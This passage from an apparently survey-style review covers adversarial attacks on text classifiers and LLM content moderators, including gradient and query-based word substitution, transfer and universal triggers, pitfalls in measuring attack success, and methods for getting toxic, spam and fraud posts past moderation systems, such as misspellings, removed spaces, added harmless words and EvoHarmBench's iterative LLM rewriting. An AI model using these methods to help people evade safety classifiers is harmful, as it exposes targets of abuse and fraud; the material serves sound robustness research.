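An attacker with white-box access can skip most of the queries. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, treat a text as a row of switches. For each position i and each character a, the switch xᵢ(a) is 1 if that character is in that position and 0 if not. Let J be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. Replacing character a with character b turns one switch off and another on, so the loss changes by approximately

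J(x′) − J(x) ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a).

One forward and one backward pass through the network give all of these derivatives. A 200-character post in a 70-character alphabet has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character replacements. An attacker who sees only scores would need 13,800 queries to test them all, while one who has the gradient can estimate all their effects from those two passes. The estimates assume that the loss changes linearly, so the attacker still has to test the most promising replacements. For the restaurant's classifier, the same calculation gives the exact change in the sum z. Replacing "dreadful" with "woeful" changes z by 0 − 2.5 = −2.5.

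An attacker can alter an image by following the gradient in small steps, but Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that doing this to text usually produces a list of numbers that matches no real word. HotFlip avoids this problem by considering only swaps of one whole character or word for another. It fooled a news-topic classifier on 98% of texts when it could change up to 10% of the characters. But it found very few word replacements that met strict constraints on meaning and grammar, and with one or two replacements it succeeded on only 2% of film reviews. Even full access to a model therefore does not help much when hardly any changes are acceptable.

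An attacker who sees only labels can't rank the words by deleting them one at a time, because deleting a single word rarely changes the label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) therefore describes a program that replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then restores the original words one by one as long as the label stays wrong. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also make up for the missing scores by counting how often a change at each position coincided with a wrong label.

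In tests by Guo and colleagues, an attack that used only the classifier's labels succeeded more often than one that used its scores. With 50 queries per short film review, the score-based attack, TextFooler, fooled BERT on 14% of the reviews, while the label-only attack, LBA, fooled it on 91%. With 150 queries, the figures were 73% and 95%, and LBA changed a smaller share of the words. These results complicate the widely accepted view, which *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) repeats, that attackers who see scores need fewer queries. Scores can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker can ignore them. TextFooler did badly because it uses its first queries to rank words and has few left for replacing them. The high success rates of label-only attacks also include many texts whose meaning was spoiled. With 50 queries, GPT-4o recognised the original opinion in only 61% to 66% of the altered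 reviews, compared with 91.5% of the originals.

Label-only attacks matter for LLM detectors that return only an answer. Guo and colleagues also attacked a version of GPT-4o. With 50 queries per text, their method changed the model's answer on 72% of the short film reviews.

### Families of attack

Attacks differ most in the changes they permit. Some edit single characters, which can make an important word unrecognisable to the classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that after one edit to a word, a classifier that reads individual letters often represented it more like unrelated words than like the original.

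Word substitution is difficult because the new word must mean the same as the original in context. TextFooler takes its candidates from a fixed map of word meanings without considering the rest of the sentence, so it once replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing someone money. BERT-ATTACK instead uses BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words, to find words that fit the sentence. A word that fits can still change the meaning, as when "dog" replaces "cat" in "I like the cat". BERT-ATTACK therefore leaves the original word visible when BERT generates candidates, and uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when it attacks sentiment classifiers.

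Both methods are greedy, meaning that they settle one word before they move on to the next. This fails when words back each other up. If either of two insults is enough to get a comment flagged, deleting just one of them hardly changes the score, and both seem unimportant. Population search deals better with such combinations. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, use a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

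1. Create a group of versions of the text, each with one word replaced.
2. Submit them all, and stop if any of them gets the wrong label.
3. Otherwise pick pairs of versions, favouring those with the best scores, and combine each pair by taking every word at random from one or the other.
4. Replace one more word in each new version, and return to step 2.

This search fooled a film-review classifier on 97% of texts, compared with 52% for a greedy search that used the same kind of replacements. It also changed fewer words, 14.7% compared with 19%.

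Whole-sentence paraphrase changes the word order and grammar as well as the words. SCPN, an older system that Przybyła and colleagues tested, writes several paraphrases of a text without using the classifier's scores. It makes only about 12 queries per text, so it has few chances to succeed, and it can't use failed attempts to improve later ones. It also changes far more of the text than necessary.

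An attack can combine a language model's fluent paraphrases with a guided search. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), a language model first rephrases the text. The attack then splits each rephrasing into small edits and looks for a combination that changes the classifier's label. It can leave out edits it doesn't need, which helps preserve the meaning.

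A language model can also run the search. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and three LLMs paraphrased statements to change the verdict of a lie-detection classifier. Both groups received the classifier's confidence after each attempt, and the LLMs' prompts included their earlier attempts. Each LLM used this feedback to choose what to change next, without a separate program to rank words or list synonyms.

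### Text length and query budget

For a search that ranks words and then replaces them, the number of queries is roughly

Q ≈ n + m × k,

where n is the number of words in the text, m is the number of words the program tries to replace, and k is the average number of candidates it submits for each. Both n and m tend to grow with the length of the text. Li, Ma and colleagues compared three methods on BERT classifiers, with these average numbers of queries per text:

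| Texts | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news items | 43 | 213 | 357 | 3,495 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 273 | 743 | 6,137 |
| Film reviews | 215 | 454 | 1,134 | 6,493 |
| News articles, real and fake | 885 | 1,558 | 4,403 | 28,508 |

Genetic search takes many queries because it submits a group of versions in every round. Long texts require more queries but also have more words to change. Alzantot and colleagues had less success with sentences that averaged nine words, fooling the classifier on 70% of them, because they could change at most 25% of the words, or about two per sentence.

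Real attackers can rarely send hundreds of queries unnoticed, and *TextHacker* (2022) reports that genetic search does poorly even with 2,000. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) tested attacks with a limit of 10 queries per text on eight datasets covering spam, sensitive information, disinformation and toxicity. TextFooler failed on every text in seven datasets and succeeded on 0.2% of texts in the eighth. Ten queries aren't even enough to rank the words of an 11-word comment. DeepWordBug, which makes character edits, fooled the classifier on 8% of the comments in one of the toxicity datasets.

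### Transfer between models

An attacker can avoid the limit by preparing the text against a different model, called a surrogate. This works if the two models share a weakness, which is likely when they have learned the same incidental cues from similar data. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied how the models' architecture, their size and the way they split and represent words affect whether an attack transfers from one model to another. They then searched for a group of models where a text that fools all of them also fools almost any other model. They attribute such texts partly to biases in the training data, and used the texts to derive word-replacement rules that developers can use to diagnose a classifier.

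Ordinary adversarial examples transfer much less reliably. Jin and colleagues gave two classifiers film reviews that had been altered to fool another one. These classifiers still labelled 75% to 90% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with about 90% of unaltered reviews. Transfer was stronger for pairs of short sentences, where accuracy fell to between 49% and 68%. Similar models also seem to share more weaknesses. In a sentence-pair task, Li, Ma and colleagues found that each of two sizes of BERT was 43% to 45% accurate on examples made for the other, but about 60% accurate on examples made for an older type of network. Przybyła and colleagues likewise expect attacks on a BERT classifier to work on other detectors built on BERT. This is a concern because many developers start from the same few base models.

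Some attacks search for a single phrase that changes the label of many texts when added to them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that phrases found with an older network lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14% to 51%. Phrases found with one set of film reviews lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on another set by 18% to 34%. Because such a phrase isn't tied to any particular text, it has to rely on something that both classifiers learned.

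Q-faker, an attack by Na and colleagues, relies entirely on transfer. They trained a surrogate for the same task as the victim but on different data, and used its gradients to steer a language model as it wrote the altered text. The attack made one attempt per text and never queried the victim. It succeeded on 55% and 43% of texts in the two sensitive-information datasets, but on only 5% and 0.7% in the two spam datasets. These rates overstate the attack's success, because Q-faker keeps only the first half of the original text and has the language model write a new ending. Someone who wants to spread a particular false claim could lose it if it appears in the second half.

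## How attack success is measured, and when the measure misleads

Attack software skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so researchers usually calculate the attack success rate as

attack success rate = (texts whose label the attack changes) / (texts the classifier got right).

Suppose a detector reads 100 harmful posts and already misses 10. An attack alters the other 90 and gets 72 of them past the detector, a success rate of 80%. People then read those 72 posts and find that 18 have lost their harmful message. That leaves 54 posts that evade the detector and are still harmful, or 60% of the 90 attempts. Dividing by all 100 posts instead would give 54%.

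| What the figure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that change the label | 72/90 | 80% |
| Attempts that change the label and stay harmful | 54/90 | 60% |
| All posts that pass, including the 10 missed anyway | 82/100 | 82% |
| All posts that pass and are harmful | 64/100 | 64% |

Many papers instead report accuracy after the attack, which is 18% here because the detector still flags 18 of the 100 posts. This figure mixes the attack's effect with the detector's ordinary mistakes. If the detector had caught only 50 of the posts before the attack, the same 80% success rate would have left an accuracy of 10%. Accuracy also counts as errors another 18 posts that the detector is right to pass because they lost their message.

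LLM detectors sometimes refuse to answer, so evaluators must also choose how to count refusals. *PivotAttack* (2026) excludes texts that the detector refuses to judge. If the detector in the example had refused to judge 10 of the 18 posts that the attack failed on, excluding them would raise the success rate from 80% to 90%. But a platform that treats a refusal as a flag would have stopped those 10 posts.

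### What similarity scores miss

To find the 18 posts that lost their message, someone has to read all 72. Researchers usually let software estimate whether the meaning has survived. The simplest estimate counts the single-character edits that turn one text into the other and divides by the length of the longer one:

similarity = 1 − edits/length.

"The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1982" differ in one of 25 characters, so their character similarity is 0.96, although at most one of them is true. Deleting "not" and a space from "The bridge is not safe" reverses its meaning but leaves a similarity of 0.82. A faithful paraphrase of the original, such as "Nobody should cross that bridge", scores much lower.

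A sentence encoder is meant to give a better measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. It turns each text into a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way. In the simplest encoder, each word has its own list and the sentence's list is their average. If the words' lists are all unrelated and equally long, replacing one word in a 20-word sentence gives a cosine of 19/20, or 0.95, whether the new word is a harmless variant or a different person's name. Real encoders take context into account, but changing a single name, number or "not" can still have little effect on the sentence's list. Swapping a word for its opposite is especially hard to detect because opposites occur in similar sentences and so tend to have similar lists.

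TextFooler checks its output with such an encoder, but it still changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reports that TextFooler replaced "China" with "porcelain" in a customer's complaint about importing cables from the US and China. People compared altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). They rated 76 of the 100 reviews with a changed name 3 or higher. Those 100 reviews averaged 3.12, compared with 2.82 for all altered reviews.

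Encoders are still a standard way to measure whether an altered text keeps its meaning, and *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses one. *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla classifiers, acknowledges that its encoder can overestimate how much meaning very short texts keep, and that nobody had yet checked the altered texts by hand.

Software can rate the preservation of meaning much higher than people do. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of over 99% against misinformation classifiers. It uses the BODEGA score, which combines success with automatic measures of similarity. For claims altered to fool the most resistant classifier, the software rated the preservation of meaning at 0.84 out of 1. Human judges, who saw mostly these claims, decided that 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning,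 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. If 7% is typical, the attack produces about seven usable false claims per hundred attempts.

### Asking people

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to check systematically whether attacks met the standards claimed for them. People rated their agreement that the changes made by TextFooler and by a genetic search preserved the meaning of reviews, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that the researchers required. A grammar checker found that 38% of the alterations introduced errors. People shown a mixture of original and altered sentences told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

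The researchers then added the grammar checker and tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of the drop came from requiring replacement words to be closer in meaning to the originals. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

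This experiment also shows why success rates from different papers are hard to compare. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic search, but its lead came from looser limits, not a better search method. When Morris and colleagues gave both methods the same limits, the genetic search did slightly better, with 95% against 91% under loose limits and 12% against 11% under strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

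*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) shows that even the strict attack often succeeds by producing wrong verb forms, which the grammar checker cannot detect. A search that must pass an automatic check will tend to exploit the check's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They used nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers for film and service reviews, and asked 378 people to judge over 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. Each person first read five altered and five unrelated original texts, one at a time, and said whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

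People gave the correct label to 72% of the altered texts, compared with 89% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that 28% of the altered texts fail because people assign them a different label. But people also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 of those 28 points. For two of the attacks, people were right only 55% of the time, little better than guessing, while for four others the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. People suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. The researchers conclude that where people read the text, the attacks would succeed less often in practice than tests on models alone suggest.

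*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) suggests that the alterations are less conspicuous. It collected 3,715 judgements of film reviews on a scale from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered). The average was 2.05 for originals and 2.42 for texts from four attacks. Readers rated 27% of the altered texts as probably or certainly altered, but also 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the figures become 71% and 61%. A yes-or-no question like the one in the 2023 study forces doubtful readers to choose, which may explain part of that study's 60%. The 11 automatic similarity measures tested were almost useless for predicting suspicion, as none had a correlation with the human scores stronger than 0.14.

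Changes may be even harder to notice in long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people in a simulated peer review had trouble locating synonym replacements even when they knew someone had attacked the paper.

These studies mostly used reviews, and the ratings that Asthana and colleagues collected suggest that altered abuse keeps its label more often.

### Does the change have to go unnoticed?

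*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers do not need their changes to go unnoticed, much as Gilmer and colleagues had argued about images. Someone who posts abuse does not mind if the text looks odd, as long as the message is still clear. The paper therefore ranks attack success, preservation of the harmful message and a low number of queries above small changes and good grammar.

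They also object to testing on harmless tasks. Their collection, Advbench, has ten datasets, two each for misinformation, disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information. The attacker sees only the classifier's label. Alongside published attacks, they tested ROCKET, a program that imitates the crude edits of ordinary users and requires no knowledge of language technology. Three people scored samples of the altered texts from 0 (harmful message lost) to 2 (fully preserved). The table shows results for a BERT classifier of offensive tweets. The message scores are averages over samples from two toxicity datasets.

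| Attack | Success rate | Queries per text | Message score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

DeepWordBug has the highest success rate, but it ranks second in harmful successes if we treat half of an attack's message score as the share of its successes that stay abusive. On that assumption, the rate of harmful successes is about 72% for ROCKET, 44% for DeepWordBug and 10% for BERT-ATTACK.

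Crude edits did not have an advantage on every task. ROCKET succeeded on only 1% and 7% of texts in the spam datasets and 4% and 7% in the misinformation datasets, where the texts are also much longer. Some of Advbench's labels are also poor proxies for harm. One "disinformation" dataset separates verified from unverified product reviews, but an unverified review may be honest. All the results come from one classifier. A platform that corrects spelling before classifying text might stop many of the edits.

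The two sides agree on more than the 2022 paper's title suggests. Dyrmishi and colleagues also require an attack to preserve the message, and they accept that the right criteria depend on the threat. Yangyi Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. They still disagree about whether an attack fails if readers notice the alteration, and the answer depends on who the readers are.

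A phishing email or a fake review has to deceive its reader, so it matters whether the reader suspects the text was altered. In the example with 54 harmful successes, suppose readers ignore any text they suspect. In the 2023 survey, 40% of altered texts escaped suspicion, compared with 79% of originals, so the 54 texts would have the effect of about 27 unaltered ones. In the 2025 figures, 73% of altered texts and 83% of originals were not judged probably altered, so the 54 texts would have the effect of about 47. Both estimates are rough, since a reader may believe a false claim despite noticing a strange word in it.

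An abusive post can do harm even when readers notice that it has been altered. A willing audience overlooks the alteration, and the person the post insults may still be hurt. For these readers, all 54 posts count. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, allow for this in their definition of success, which requires that the moderation system pass a text and that people still recognise the harm in it. Their attack uses visual cues that people notice and moderation models mostly miss. With three queries per text, people recognised the harmful content in over 86% of cases, while each of thirteen moderation systems detected less than 1%. The changes are deliberately conspicuous, so the attack would have counted as a failure under a test that required unnoticeable changes.

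Human moderators are a third kind of reader. They may see a post that evaded the detector, for instance because a user reported it. If the abuse is still easy to recognise, they can easily remove the post, and the alteration may show them that the writer was trying to evade the detector. An attacker who expects human review therefore needs a message that the audience understands but moderators do not. None of these studies measured whether attacks achieve this.

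### When the answer should change but doesn't

Attack success rates count unwanted changes of label. A classifier can also fail by keeping its label when a small edit has changed the correct one. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call such texts obstinate adversarial examples:

f(x) = y,  f(x′) = y,  but the true label of x′ is no longer y.

In one example, a classifier correctly labelled two questions about the difference between analogue and digital systems as duplicates. After "sameness" replaced "difference" in one question, it still labelled them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence. A fact-checking system would make the same kind of mistake if it kept the verdict "supported" after someone inserted "not" into a true claim.

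Training a model to resist synonym attacks can make it more likely to miss real changes in meaning. The researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another while randomly replacing words with synonyms, so that it would learn to ignore such replacements. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the share of texts in which replacing a word with its opposite left the label unchanged rose from 56% to 63% for BERT, and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa. A paper that reported only the synonym attacks would have shown a clear improvement. Even a classifier that gives every text the same label has an attack success rate of zero.

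Hannah Chen and colleagues then trained the models to treat synonyms as similar and opposites as different. For BERT, this lowered the failure rate on opposites to about 35%, but the model lost some of its protection against synonym attacks, which succeeded 26% of the time. They also tried a toxicity dataset, where adding toxic words produced obstinate examples almost every time. They left this dataset out of their results because they could not observe a trade-off with a failure rate already near 100%.

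### Robustness that comes from the scores

A low success rate may also mean that the attack could not search properly. Classifiers are miscalibrated when their scores do not match how often they are right, for instance when they give nearly every answer a confidence of 99.99% but are right 89% of the time. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, show that this can hide weaknesses without removing them. With two labels, an operator can make a classifier overconfident by dividing its sum z by a small number T, called the temperature:

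score = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).

Dividing z by T changes no labels at a threshold of 0.5, because z/T has the same sign as z. For the restaurant's review, z is 2, and deleting "cold" lowers it to 1.5. At T = 1, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.82. At T = 0.05, both scores equal 1 to twelve decimal places, so the deletion gives almost no information to an attack that ranks words by their effect on the score.

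Under attack by TextFooler, the accuracy of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on film reviews was 18%. After the researchers made its scores overconfident in this way, accuracy under the same attack was 54%, although the model still gave every text the same label as before. Under DeepWordBug, accuracy rose from 20% to 66%. Some training methods meant to make models robust cause the same overconfidence by accident, and their developers may mistake it for protection. Most of the gain disappears when the attacker rescales the scores, so Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling in every robustness test. An attack that uses only labels provides another check, since the temperature does not affect the labels.

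### Queries that the rate leaves out

Success rates also mean little unless the query budget is realistic. Altering the 90 posts in the example would take about 12,500 submissions at BERT-ATTACK's average of 139 queries per post, about 1,700 at ROCKET's average, and 270 at three queries per post. On one Advbench dataset of news articles, BERT-ATTACK averaged nearly 4,000 queries per article and succeeded on only 7% of the articles.

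Some query counts leave out the queries made during training. *RL-ATTACK*, for example, trains its attacking program in advance and counts only the queries it makes while altering each text. This is reasonable if the attacker trains on a private copy of the detector or a substitute, where nobody can notice the queries. But if the program trains on the live detector, the operator sees those queries too and may ban the attacker before the first counted attempt.

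## Evading toxicity and hate speech detectors

A person who posts abuse wants other people to understand it, so evasion only works if the detector misses something that readers notice. Readers can recognise an oddly spelled word from its shape or sound. They know a friendly sentence does not cancel the insult next to it, and they notice hostility that no single word expresses. Detectors have trouble with all three, but a change that defeats one kind of detector may hardly affect another.

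### What readers notice and detectors miss

Before scoring a text, a detector splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A detector with a fixed list of whole words treats every misspelling as the same unknown word, much as the restaurant's classifier had no weight for "woeful". A detector that counts short sequences of letters loses less information. If someone swaps the two middle letters of an eight-letter word, four of its six three-letter sequences change, but the detector can still use the other two. BERT and LLMs split an unfamiliar spelling into smaller pieces. Whether they connect those pieces with the usual word depends on the spellings in their training data.

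Spellings based on sound cause the same difficulty. A Chinese reader can recognise a word written with the wrong characters if they sound right, but the detector receives tokens for the wrong characters, which have meanings of their own. Tokens also omit much of the emphasis and layout that readers use, which helps explain why moderation systems missed the visual cues in the attack by Yang and colleagues.

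Harmless words can hide harmful ones from a detector that reduces the whole text to one number. Suppose a detector averages the scores of the words in a text. A ten-word insult whose scores add up to 8 has an average of 0.8, above a threshold of 0.5. Adding ten words that score zero lowers the average to 0.4, although the insult is unchanged. The restaurant's classifier adds weights instead of averaging them, so neutral words don't affect it. But a larger classifier of this type also learns negative weights for words that are common in harmless texts, and adding those words lowers the sum. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) points out that hateful words make an ordinary text hateful, but adding ordinary words to a hateful text need not make it harmless.

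A hostile message may also contain no hostile word. "We finished the newspaper before the soup came" is a complaint about slow service, but the restaurant's classifier gives it a score of only 0.27 because none of its words has a weight. Coded language is even harder to detect. If a group of regulars calls food poisoning "the chef's special", a human newcomer will miss the complaint too. Every kind of detector has this problem, because the text leaves out information that its intended readers already know. LLMs have the best chance of recognizing such messages, since their training covers so much general knowledge, but a code may be newer than their training data. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen et al., 2026) cites a benchmark on which many systems that detect explicit hate fail when the hostility takes the form of a reasoned argument.

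In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) altered English comments in nine ways and tested nine existing detectors on them, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives a rough comparison by averaging their results over all nine detectors; random guessing would score 50%.

| Change to the comments | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Altered spelling (six kinds) | 58% |
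| Abbreviations and slang | 53% |
| Added surrounding text (two kinds) | 72% |

Overall accuracy was 14% to 36% lower on altered comments than on unaltered ones, depending on the detector. Added text reduced accuracy the least. The detectors did little better than guessing on comments with abbreviations and slang, the alterations closest to coded language.

### From nine phrases to automated attacks

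In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of abusive words in nine toxic phrases that Perspective's website offered as examples. The phrases were still recognizable as insults, but their toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. The researchers chose the changes by trial and error, and random misspellings worked less well. A change that hid a word in one phrase usually hid the same word in others, so an attacker could build a reusable list. Nine phrases are too few to estimate a success rate.

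Gröndahl and colleagues automated such changes. They rebuilt seven published hate speech classifiers and altered the hateful test texts in six ways, without using the classifiers' inner workings. They then tried adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. The table shows F-scores for hate speech (1 is perfect) for a classifier that counts letter sequences and a neural network that processes whole words.

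| Change to hateful texts | Letter-based | Letter-based, retrained | Word-based | Word-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Typing errors | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Harmless words added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

At least one change to the text completely defeated every word-based classifier, but no change completely defeated a letter-based one. Removing the spaces from a comment turns it into a single unknown word for a word-based classifier. Retraining on such comments does not help, because the next comment will be a different unknown word.

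Added words hurt both types of classifier, but the score of one word-based classifier, trained to separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, dropped only from 0.50 to 0.45. Most of its non-hateful training examples were offensive, so harmless words did not count as strong evidence against hate. How well an attack works can therefore depend on what the other labels are, even when the hateful texts stay the same.

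Gröndahl and colleagues also retested the altered phrases from 2017 on Perspective. The scores had risen from between 0.02 and 0.20 to between 0.38 and 0.94, so Jigsaw had evidently improved the model. A new combination of changes still brought all nine phrases below 0.40, the upper limit of Perspective's range for text unlikely to be toxic.

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, likewise report that the 2017 phrases receive high toxicity scores and that the old attack no longer works. The paper cites nothing later than 2019 and describes a class project, so the test probably dates from about 2019. Their own changes moved between 31% and 80% of a collection of tweets out of the toxic range. For one kind of change, the figure rises from 50% to 84% if texts that Perspective could not score count as successes, though an operator could send those texts to a reviewer. By either count,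 correcting the published examples had not removed the underlying weakness.

Perspective was still running in early December 2026, a few weeks before its closure, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and higher usage limits after February. Publishers who switch to another detector will have to test it themselves, since results from Perspective may not apply to it.

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh et al., 2023) introduced ToxicTrap, an attack that combines the usual search loop with synonyms and altered spellings. It succeeds only if the classifier labels a toxic text benign. If the classifier can assign several labels at once, such as insult, threat and obscenity, the attack must also remove every toxic label, because any one of them would be enough to flag the text. This stricter goal made little difference to the success rate on toxic Wikipedia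 comments, which was 98.7% against a classifier with several labels and 99.3% against one with a single toxic label. Against a classifier that sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and benign, ToxicTrap succeeded on 72%. It needed about 50 queries per text in all three cases.

When a language model supplied the replacement words in these experiments, it sometimes swapped an insult for a harmless noun. Bespalov and colleagues recommend taking synonyms from a map of word meanings instead.

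ToxicTrap only disguises existing abuse. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) asked whether software could also generate unfamiliar kinds of abuse. They divided toxic comments into identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit remarks. They then left out one kind at a time and gave several programs 25 comments of the other kinds to start from. A generated text had to get past Perspective and belong to the missing kind.

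Replacing words with synonyms got 6% to 20% of the texts past Perspective, and rewriting them with a small language model got 35% to 49% past. But hardly any texts met both conditions. With the best method, 5.4% did for threats, 5% for identity attacks and 2% to 4% for the other kinds. These figures are uncertain because each comes from samples of 50 texts, where 5% is two or three, and because the LLM that sorted the texts by kind agreed with human labels only 76% to 86% of the time. Even so, a defender could not have relied on any of these programs to reveal the next kind of abuse before users invented it.

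More recent tests suggest that the older attacks still work. Becker and colleagues repeated HateBench, a 2025 study that attacked detectors with hateful texts from LLMs. Perspective and the academic detector TweetHate were about as easy to evade as the original study reported, and replacing words was still the most effective method. OpenAI's newer moderation model was slightly more robust than its predecessor.

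Becker and colleagues also found that the original study slightly overstated the danger. One detector had let through 6 of its 120 test texts before anyone altered them. With a new random sample, attack success rates were about six percentage points lower on average. Paraphrases also often lost the original message. Of ten that the researchers read, five no longer targeted the same group and four were no longer hateful.

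### Language models as moderators

Users whose posts are blocked by an LLM moderator can reword them and try again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tests how well LLMs withstand such repeated attempts. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, collected 5,002 disguised posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. Content moderation experts wrote down what each post really meant and how its writer had disguised it. Software then grouped posts with similar messages and disguises into 229 clusters.

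The attack works on one cluster at a time:

1. An LLM rewrites all posts in the cluster according to a shared strategy.
2. The moderator under test decides whether to block each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. An LLM compares each rewrite with the original and rates how recognisable the harmful intent still is, from 0 to 1.
4. An LLM studies the failures and proposes a better strategy, which the program keeps only if it raises the cluster's score.

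The score of a cluster with n posts is

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ bᵢ × cᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 if rewrite i gets past the moderator and 0 if not, and cᵢ is the rating from step 3. A clear message that the moderator blocks adds nothing, and neither does a message that passes but has lost its harmful intent. After twelve rounds, Jian and colleagues counted a rewrite as a success if it passed with a rating of at least 0.5.

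The study tested thirteen moderators. Seven were leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other six were two versions each of three small open models.

| Kind of post | Leading models, average | Leading models, lowest to highest | Small models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 62.5% | 46.8–78.6% | 95.3% |
| Spam | 78.0% | 61.7–91.6% | 82.9% |
| Advertising and outside contacts | 82.2% | 79.2–87.2% | 86.0% |
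| Gambling and fraud | 89.8% | 71.2–97.7% | 99.7% |
| Pornography | 91.7% | 78.9–98.5% | 93.4% |
| All posts | 80.3% | 73.0–88.8% | 91.2% |

The leading models missed 38.4% of the posts before any rewriting. If all of those still counted as successes for the attack at the end, the attack got about 68% of the remaining posts past the moderator, most of them in the early rounds. A test without rewriting can be very misleading: in one cluster of posts that sent readers to outside social media accounts, the leading models missed none of the originals but an average of 94% of the final rewrites.

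Abusive posts were the hardest to disguise from the leading models. Jian and colleagues suggest that pornography and gambling can be described more flexibly and in code. The audience may also matter, since a gambling advertisement only has to reach people who know the code, while an insult normally has to be clear to its target. Evasion may still be more serious for abuse, because one threat that reaches its target can do more harm than hundreds of ignored spam messages.

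#### How far the 80.3% can be trusted

An LLM rated harmful intent, so Jian and colleagues had people check 438 rewrites that had passed the moderators. People recognised the intent in 84% of the rewrites that the LLM had counted as successes and in 77% of those it had rejected. The researchers therefore call their success rate a conservative lower bound.

The figures do not quite support that. If 84% of the counted successes are genuine, they make up about 67% of all rewrites. The true rate would exceed 80.3% only if about six in seven of the remaining rewrites had also passed the moderator, which seems unlikely for the stronger models. The LLM also saw the original post beside the rewrite, which makes a hidden meaning much easier to find than it is for ordinary readers, who see only the rewrite.

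The attacker in these tests received an explanation of every moderation decision, which gave it much better information than most social network users have. When Jian and colleagues took rewrites made for one leading model and submitted them unchanged to another, 49% to 55% evaded detection, only 14 to 21 percentage points more than the share of original posts that the second model missed.

Success also depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the rewriter in the main tests, achieved 73.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-32B achieved 39.9%, and GPT-5.5 only 12.3%, mostly because it refused the task, removed the harmful content or added warnings. However, attackers can choose a model that refuses less often. When Becker and colleagues asked nine LLMs for hateful texts, three OpenAI models produced none, while a small Mistral model complied more than two-thirds of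 the time.

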